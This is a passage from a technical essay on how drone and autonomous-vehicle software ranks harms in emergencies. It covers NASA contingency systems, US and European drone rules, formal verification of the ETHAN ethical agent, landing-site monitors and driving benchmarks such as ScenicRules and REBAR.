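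The bands are so broad, though, that the drone can turn back from a smaller risk than one it accepts. With a 40% chance of losing control and a 20% chance that the crash would hurt someone, the overall chance of a casualty is 8%, and the drone continues its mission. With chances of 1% and 25%, the overall chance is only 0.25%, but the drone turns back. The first column, which Ancel and colleagues label "minimal", also covers crashes with almost a one-in-four chance of a casualty. By comparison, US launch rules set the threshold for extra safeguards at 0.001 expected casualties per failure. Langley's bands may be adequate for testing software on a research site, but they would be far too lenient over a town.

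The word "land" also leaves open whether to descend immediately or fly elsewhere first. When losing control is likely, a controlled descent is safer than a fall, but the table does not include what is underneath. A drone over a school playground may do less harm by flying another 50 metres before landing.

#### When several warnings arrive together

If more than one problem crosses its threshold, the software proposes the response that ranks highest in an order the operator sets before the flight. In the tests, immediate landing ranked first, followed by returning, holding position and continuing. Losing navigation led to a landing, and losing the main control link led to a return.

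Being too close to an obstacle led the drone to hold position. The software measures this with a safety margin:

margin = (distance − threshold)/threshold

If the threshold is 20 metres, a drone 30 metres from a pole has a margin of 50%, and one 10 metres away has a margin of −50%. A drone should stop where it is if its margin is zero or negative.

This ordering has the same weakness as EVAA's. If the drone loses its control link while a pole blocks the way home, returning outranks holding position, so the software proposes flying towards the pole. Under a better rule, the software would check that the route home was clear before proposing it. A regulator is better suited to set the order than the operator, who wants the drone back.

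A separate unit called Safeguard helps keep the drone inside its flight area. Five times a second, it predicts where the drone would land if it lost all power, much as rocket abort software does, and it warns when that path would cross the area's boundary. Another program then decides whether to change the autopilot's mode. Langley developed Safeguard to the standard NASA requires for safety-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft.

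Ancel (2024) reports further tests with small drones in which either the software or the pilot could carry out the response. Keeping the pilot involved is useful while engineers are still learning how often the software is wrong, but it slows the response, so it suits a slowly failing battery better than an aeroplane six seconds away. For this reason, an aircraft could use Langley's table to decide whether to end the flight and EVAA's monitors to handle whatever appears on the way down.

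### Rules for drones beyond the operator's sight

Contingency software matters most when the operator can't see the drone. In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly out of the operator's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with general rules for deliveries, inspections, farming and other low-altitude work. It would not allow drones to carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), so there would be no occupants to weigh against bystanders.

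The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. It sent the final text for government review on 10 July, and the review was still under way on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The agency missed an earlier deadline for the proposal, so the final rule could also be late.

The most disputed provision, as proposed, would in some circumstances require a piloted aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone. It would not apply near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on the provision in January 2026. A later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and piloted aircraft.

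Right of way is separate from priority in an emergency. A glider pilot may have a legal duty to avoid a small drone that she can't see. If she fails to, a collision would still kill her, while ditching the drone would cost only money. A drone whose software ranked hazards by right of way would hold its course. Under NASA's grading it would give way, and the final rule should make clear that a drone must do so when a collision is imminent, even if the other aircraft was supposed to yield.

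#### Containment in Europe

European rules emphasize keeping a failing drone inside a known area more. Under SORA, the risk assessment described earlier, the operator defines an operational volume, with room for handling abnormal situations, and a buffer on the ground around it. If the drone leaves the volume, the operator or the software has to bring it down within the buffer.

How reliable this containment must be depends partly on who lives beyond the buffer. Under SORA, the assessment covers the area the drone could reach in three minutes, with a minimum distance of 5 km. A drone permitted to fly over empty fields may therefore need strong containment if a town is next to them. The previous edition's stricter level required that the chance of leaving the volume be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour and that no single failure could take the drone beyond the buffer.

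A common starting point is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone at 100 metres needs 100 metres of clear ground around its flight volume. This is reasonable for a multi-rotor drone that drops steeply. A fixed-wing drone that glides ten metres for every metre it sinks could travel a kilometre from the same height, so its operator needs a wider buffer or a way to bring it down steeply.

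Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center project that does this with run-time assurance for a cargo drone that would fly low over unpopulated land. If the drone crossed its boundary, a trusted monitor would terminate the flight before it could reach a populated area.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives almost the opposite example for EVAA. With a ground collision and a boundary breach both imminent, EVAA might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary, whereas the German system would sacrifice the aircraft to protect the people beyond it. Either choice can be right, depending on what the boundary protects. Crossing a boundary around a town with a failing drone could kill someone, so it should rank as a worse harm than losing the drone, but crossing the edge of a customer's land should rank as a lesser one. A boundary monitor that stores only the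 position of the line can't distinguish these cases, so the map should also record the reason for each boundary.

#### When the link is lost

Losing the radio link doesn't put anyone in immediate danger, because the drone can still fly. But the operator can no longer correct its mistakes. Skoog compares the link to a parent holding a child's hand near a road, and EVAA was partly meant to show when a regulator could allow a drone to fly without that link.

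The European Union's product rules for several classes of small drone require a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost control link. If that fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people in the air and on the ground. Recovering the drone is not part of the requirement. In the United States, the existing rules for small drones require the pilot to check the link before take-off but do not prescribe a manoeuvre if it fails later. An operator flying beyond sight has to define the response in its own procedures and approvals.

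The usual responses to a lost link are to wait for it to come back, fly home, land at once or continue to a prepared site. Waiting often works for a brief interruption, but it uses energy. A drone with six minutes of battery left and a four-minute flight home can wait 90 seconds and still arrive with 30 seconds to spare. If it waits more than two minutes, it will come down on the way. The software should therefore set the waiting time from the remaining battery and the distance home, with a reserve for wind.

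Returning home is also a poor default if the straight route crosses a motorway or a crowd that the outbound flight avoided. Retracing the outward route is longer, but the operator has already checked it. Other pilots and air traffic controllers can plan around a drone more easily if they know its route beforehand, which is a reason to limit how much the software improvises. If an aeroplane appears on the route home, the drone should still leave its planned path to avoid it, because the lives of the people aboard matter more than predictability.

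## Proving that a vehicle obeys its ranking, and that the ranking is right

A drone whose software ranks human lives above its planned route home could still hit an aeroplane for two reasons. A programming mistake might make the software ignore its ranking in some rare combination of events. Or the software might follow the ranking, but the ranking or the information it relies on might be wrong. Engineers call the search for programming mistakes verification, and the check that they specified the right thing validation. Mathematical proof is well suited to verification but helps much less with validation, although it can expose rankings that would produce behaviour nobody intended.

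### How ETHAN compares plans

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft that was an early attempt to write a ranking of harms in a form that a computer can check. The program stores information about the aircraft and its surroundings, called beliefs because it may be wrong, along with goals and plans for reaching them.

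In normal flight, ETHAN uses plans that its programmers wrote in advance and that obey the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft. The ranking matters only when those plans run out:

1. The agent finds that no plan applies, or that the plan it tried has not worked.
2. It sends its goal and a list of relevant concerns to a separate planner. It keeps the ranking to itself, because an operator may want that to stay private.
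3. The planner returns some possible plans, each with a label for every concern it might violate.
4. The agent tries the best plan under its ranking and crosses it off if it fails.

The general ranking treats harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. Designers then turn this ranking into specific concerns for each phase of flight, because the same movement can be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. Each concern has a number, with higher numbers for worse violations.

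Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for comparing two plans in words:

- A plan that violates nothing beats a plan that violates something.
- Otherwise, the agent sets aside the concerns that both plans violate. The plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious wins.
- If the worst violations are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations wins.

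This is a strict ranking. (The formal definition in the 2013 paper has a slip in one of its two clauses, which compares a plan's violations with each other instead of with the rival plan's, so it can never be true. The slip does no damage because the other clause covers the same cases.)

### A brake failure on the runway

In one of the paper's test cases, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

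| Route | What it might violate | Ranks in the paper's text | Ranks in the paper's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, people | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With the ranks in the text, the agent turns left. Both turns might damage the aircraft, so that concern doesn't affect the choice between them, and breaking some lights is less serious than hitting a person. Turning left is also better than going straight on, because rank 2 is lower than rank 4.

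The general list treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the runway list treats damage to the airport's hardware as worse than damage to the aircraft. The paper does not explain the difference, which doesn't affect this choice because a left turn endangers both. It would matter if the aircraft had to either destroy a row of lights, without being damaged itself, or leave the runway through a gap in them and break its undercarriage. It would destroy the lights if it followed the general list and break its undercarriage if it followed the runway list. The runway list seems better, since the lights belong to somebody else and the next pilot needs them.

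More worryingly, the ranks in the code run in the opposite direction to those in the text. If the agent treated higher numbers as worse, as the paper's rule requires, it would go straight on towards the manned aircraft. Its next choice would be to turn right, towards the person. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, so this may only be an error in the printed listing. However, the listing for their next example uses the same direction as the text, so a program that read both listings in the same way would choose badly in one of them. The mistake is easy to make because "1" can mean either the top priority or the least serious harm.

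### Four places to land

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use the general list to label four possible sites where an unmanned aircraft that is low on fuel could come down. The scenario is similar to an example that Fisher, one of ETHAN's designers, gave to Flying magazine. The 2013 paper used more detailed labels and did not include an empty field.

| Landing site | Violation under the general list | Violations and ranks in 2013 |
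|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low flying (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People | People (5), low flying (2) |
| Empty public road | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), low flying (2) |
| Empty field | None | Not available |

Under the general list, the empty field is best and the field with people is worst. The power-line field and the road tie because each violates the property concern once. With the 2013 labels, the road ranks above the power-line field. Both sites endanger infrastructure and require illegally low flying, but the power-line field also endangers the aircraft and objects on the ground.

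The tie is a poor result because the two sites are dangerous in different ways. Hitting the wires could cut off a hospital's electricity, while a bus could come along the road. Software that chose between them at random would still obey the general ranking.

### What model checking established

A test checks a single run of a program, while a model checker searches every possible behaviour of a model of the program for one that breaks a stated property. Dennis's slides illustrate this with a robot that should stop if it believes there is an obstacle and follow a path if it believes there is a path. There are only four combinations of these beliefs, so the checker can try them all, including the one where the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, and the two rules conflict. The method works because the robot has already reduced its sensor data to a few beliefs.

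The 2013 paper applied model checking to a case in which another aircraft flies head-on towards the unmanned one. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. When that fails, the planner offers three plans:

- turning left, which breaks the right-turn rule;
- returning to base, which risks hitting an aircraft;
- an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft and objects on the ground, and breaks the 500-foot rule.

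The agent turns left. If the other aircraft matches that turn too, the agent returns to base. The checker let each plan succeed or fail and explored 54 states of the model, taking 21 to 25 seconds for each of four properties. One of them was

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others violate(φ₃, φ₄))

where φ₃ is the concern about hitting objects on the ground, φ₄ is the concern about hitting aircraft, □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". In words, if the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every untried plan risks either that or hitting an aircraft.

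Together, the four properties show that the agent violates a concern only when every remaining plan violates one at least as serious. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) states more generally that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and that otherwise it chooses the least unethical plan.

The four properties are not quite enough to prove that last part. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, so all four properties hold, even though the landing adds two more violations. Dennis and colleagues say similar properties can rule out such choices.

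A checker would catch the reversed ranks in the brake case if an engineer wrote the property separately, from the order in the text. It would report that the agent had headed for a manned aircraft while less serious options remained. If the engineer generated the property from the reversed numbers, the proof would succeed. The person who writes the property should therefore not copy it from the program.

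Later checks covered more cases. In one, the team left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of violations. With four concerns, each plan has 16 possible combinations, so two plans give 256 cases and three give 4,096. In another, the team kept the landing sites fixed and varied which ones the aircraft could use, to confirm that it landed on the road only when no empty field was available.

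### The house that would not evacuate

Validation can need mathematics even when the people a system affects can read its values and approve them. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work on a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. Its software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about acts with both good and bad consequences. The principle requires that the good outweigh the bad, that nobody intend the bad consequence, and that the bad consequence not be the means to the good one.

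The team gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, to represent the electricity used. They also specified that switching on the lights lets people see, that people who can see will leave when the house tells them to, and that people who leave are safe. Switching on the lights and evacuating everyone has a total value of 9, so the team expected the house to do that.

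The software ruled out switching on the lights because having them on counted as a bad consequence, however small, and was the means by which people escaped. In the model, having them on was also an intended result of the action, which breaks the condition about intention as well.

Each line of this specification looks reasonable, and most residents would probably have approved it. The researchers missed the problem themselves and at first could not agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, which would make it a side effect of the escape rather than the means of escape.

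The same principle could have worse results in a vehicle. It would forbid destroying a rocket that is heading for a town, because the loss of the rocket is a harm and is also the means of protecting people. People in a public consultation might well approve the general rule that software must never use a harm to achieve a good result, without considering cases like this.

People therefore need to approve what a system does in particular cases as well as its list of values. The team tried to verify that the smart home always evacuated people from a fire, whatever the time of day or other circumstances in the model. An aircraft's designers could check that it never lands among people when it can reach an empty field. These checks cover only the situations somebody thought to include, but they can reveal bad consequences of values that everyone has approved.

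Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat such checks whenever those values change, and report any values that conflict with standard ethics. That would be a sensible safeguard if car owners were ever allowed to set their own weights.

### What the proof takes for granted

ETHAN's proof concerns what the agent believes, so it assumes that the labels are correct. In the 2013 prototype, programmers wrote a planner for each scenario and supplied its labels by hand. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found the same weakness in case studies of similar systems, which either interpreted evidence in very simple ways or were given the information ready-made. A vehicle with a wrong label can obey its ranking and still hurt someone, as the Cruise car did after it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact.

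The labels also ignore how bad a violation is. Landing in a field with one walker and landing in a field with a music festival both violate the concern about people, so the agent ranks them equally. Counting concerns can even make the agent choose the worse plan. Suppose the designers list buildings and parked cars as separate concerns of equal rank. A plan that dents a shed and a car violates two concerns, while a plan that flattens three houses violates one, so the agent chooses the second. The 2018 review points out that ETHAN treats collisions with people and with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety, and that researchers lack a good account of what should count as one concern.

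Probability is missing too. Suppose landing on a road carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of hitting someone, while landing among power lines is certain to black out a town. If the planner labels every risk to people, however small, the aircraft lands among the power lines. If it labels only risks above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft lands on the road. The planner's cut-off works like the threshold in a strict ranking, but it isn't part of the ranking that people approve and the checker examines.

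These simplifications make the proof possible, because a checker can search every combination of a few yes-or-no labels. Researchers have found ways to add some of the missing detail. Dennis's slides describe using a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance that a person falls into a hole before a robot can intervene. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden before checking them. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that its method allows for changing surroundings and several agents, and describes a demonstration on a drone.

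In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher propose a version for cars that uses numbers instead of ranks. Keeping other road users safe and keeping passengers safe are each worth 10, and obeying the traffic rules is worth 9. Minor damage to the car carries a penalty of 1, and minor damage to an object such as a traffic sign carries a penalty of 2, which matches the order on the runway.

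In the first example, a pedestrian hurries across the road in front of a car that has a green light and another car close behind it. The software finds two plans with the same value, 10, and hands control to the human driver. With no car behind, the software brakes because the pedestrian's safety outweighs the right to proceed on green.

The pedestrian is in much more danger than the belted passengers, so the tie comes from ignoring the degree and probability of harm. Handing over control a second before a crash would rarely help, and a robotaxi may have nobody to take over. The design was still an unimplemented proposal.

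### Certifying a landing-site detector

If a proof depends on correct labels, regulators need evidence about the software that produces them. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, considered what that evidence should be for a drone carrying defibrillators over a city. The 7 kg drone flies at about 120 metres. If it fell without a parachute, it would hit the ground at 48.5 metres per second with about 8,200 joules of energy.

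They graded the possible outcomes from 1 to 5. Causing an accident between vehicles scores 5 because several people could die, and hitting someone on the ground scores 4. Starting a fire or hitting a building or power line scores 3, and hitting a parked car scores 2. A parachute lowers the score for hitting a person from 4 to 2, but a drone that drifts gently onto a busy road can still cause a fatal pile-up. They conclude that the drone must avoid roads above all else, and may land near people only with a parachute or something equally effective.

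ETHAN's aircraft, by contrast, ranks a road above a field with people. The two rankings are compatible, because ETHAN's road is empty and its case includes no parachute. But they show that a ranking of landing sites made for one aircraft may not suit another.

Guerin and colleagues proposed conditions under which SORA could give credit for choosing a landing site from live camera images:

| Level | What the choice of site must achieve | Evidence |
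|---|---|---|
| Low | Avoids high-risk areas in the conditions of the planned flight | The operator's declaration |
| Medium | Also allows for wind, delays, single faults and the drone's behaviour | Tests on public data and in the place of use, plus a run-time monitor for any machine learning |
| High | The same as medium | Also independent validation and tests in a wide range of light and weather |

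#### How the monitor works

Their own detector uses a neural network to label each pixel of a camera image with one of eight categories, and then proposes a site away from roads and cars. A monitor re-examines the proposed site by running the network ten times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. If the results vary widely, the network is uncertain. A pixel passes only if

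μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

where μ is its average score for a category such as road, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varies. The limit of 0.125 is one in eight, the score that a random guess would give each category. A pixel with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 passes, with a total of 0.11. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the total is 0.17 and the pixel fails.

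If the monitor rejects a site, the drone tries another. If it has no time left, it stops its motors and opens its parachute. Checking one site took less than five seconds on a powerful graphics card, while checking the full image took more than a minute.

In the first results, the network missed much of the road in an image taken at sunset, which was unlike its training images. The monitor flagged large parts of the missed road, but the team acknowledges that the monitor still missed many areas containing roads. Since landing on a road is the worst outcome in the team's ranking, that version was far from ready for certification.

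In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) compared three monitors on a set of images, some with simulated sensor faults and bad weather. They found their system much safer than opening a parachute on the spot, which is what the drone would otherwise do.

This later system's ranking of acceptable sites is more questionable. It gives low vegetation a hazard score of 0, people 1, unidentified objects 2 and trees 3, then averages the scores over the site and divides by 3. A lawn with people covering a tenth of it scores 0.03, while a lawn with trees covering a fifth scores 0.2. If both are equally far from roads, the drone chooses to land on the lawn with people.

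The researchers reason that a parachute makes people safe and that trees could hide something dangerous. But if the 7 kg drone descended at 5 metres per second, it would still land with about 88 joules of kinetic energy, nearly six times the FAA guide's 1% casualty level for rocket debris. The monitor checks the labels and would not detect badly chosen hazard scores.

#### When caution makes landing more dangerous

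A monitor can also do harm by rejecting a safe landing site. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) points out that in an emergency there may be no other safe site.

Suppose 5% of the landing sites a drone's detector proposes contain a road (all figures here are invented). A monitor rejects 80% of these sites, but also 30% of the good ones. After any rejection, the drone opens its parachute where it is, with a 20% chance of landing on a road. The monitor then raises the overall chance of landing on a road from 5% to 7.5%. If it rejected only 10% of the good sites, the chance would fall to 3.7%. A regulator should therefore ask how often the whole system lands somewhere dangerous, as well as how many bad sites the monitor catches.

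Newer monitors use other signs of error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers aircraft that find a runway by camera, includes methods that check whether successive results are consistent. For example, a runway that appears in one image and vanishes in the next is probably a mistake. According to the paper, such checks tend to be specific to one application, so a check designed for runways may not work for a city park.

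### Testing against a ranking

A model checker can't easily search software that has learned to drive from data and has no short list of plans, but engineers can still test it in simulation and compare its behaviour with a ranking. Such tests can also reveal priorities that nobody wrote down. *ScenicRules* describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The Tesla in effect put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, which few people would approve as a general rule.

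The benchmark includes 19 driving rules and scores a drive by adding up the weights of the rules it breaks. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the rule against collisions has a weight of 8, the next has 4, and the two tied at the bottom have 1 each. A car that crashes and also passes too close to something on its right scores 9. Breaking all three lower rules scores 6, which is less than the 8 for a collision alone, so the sum preserves the strict ranking.

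This score has the same limitation as ETHAN's labels, because it counts a crash at 5 km/h the same as one at 50 km/h, which has a hundred times the energy. *ScenicRules* therefore also measures the severity of each violation, but the result depends on the measure chosen. Scoring clearance by the closest approach favours a car that is always slightly too close over one that comes very close once, while adding up all the violations can favour the second car. The benchmark's rules agreed well with people's preferences between recorded drives, and its scenarios exposed failures in existing driving software.

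Testing can also help vehicles avoid situations where they would need the ranking. Reuel (2022), in *Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, proposes using a simulator to search for the most likely ways a vehicle could end up in a situation where every action breaks a rule. For a delivery drone, such a search might find a street where a motor failure would leave only a playground and a busy road within reach, and the operator could then change the drone's route.

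#### Changing the priorities

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for autonomous systems and try it on a simulated military drone that searches for equipment such as mobile radar. In one demonstration, they ran the drone twice, changing only the order of priority among its targets, and it searched in a different order and flew a different path. This is evidence that the stated priorities control the drone's behaviour, but the drone was ranking targets rather than harms, and two runs are only an illustration.

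The main test used 215 simulated set-ups that varied the direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, and the number and distance of nearby civilians. The drone was good at recognising civilians and military targets, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in the easier set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

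The drone often had correct labels but did not take them into account. ETHAN could instead make bad decisions because its labels are wrong, since the proof that its decisions are sound depends on correct labels. Testing each part separately could miss either problem, so a vehicle also needs tests of the whole chain from camera to manoeuvre.

*REBAR* scores a system by the lowest difficulty among the tests it passes, and reports the share of tests it passes as a separate confidence figure. In the paper's worked example, a system that passes every test scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%, so a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the system that failed.

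Engineers could usefully test a failing vehicle by changing its priorities, if they swapped harms instead of targets. They would need cases where the swap changes the correct action. The runway brake failure would not test a swap between damage to the aircraft and damage to the airport's hardware, because the aircraft turns left under either order. A choice between scraping the lights and breaking the undercarriage would show whether the software had followed the change.
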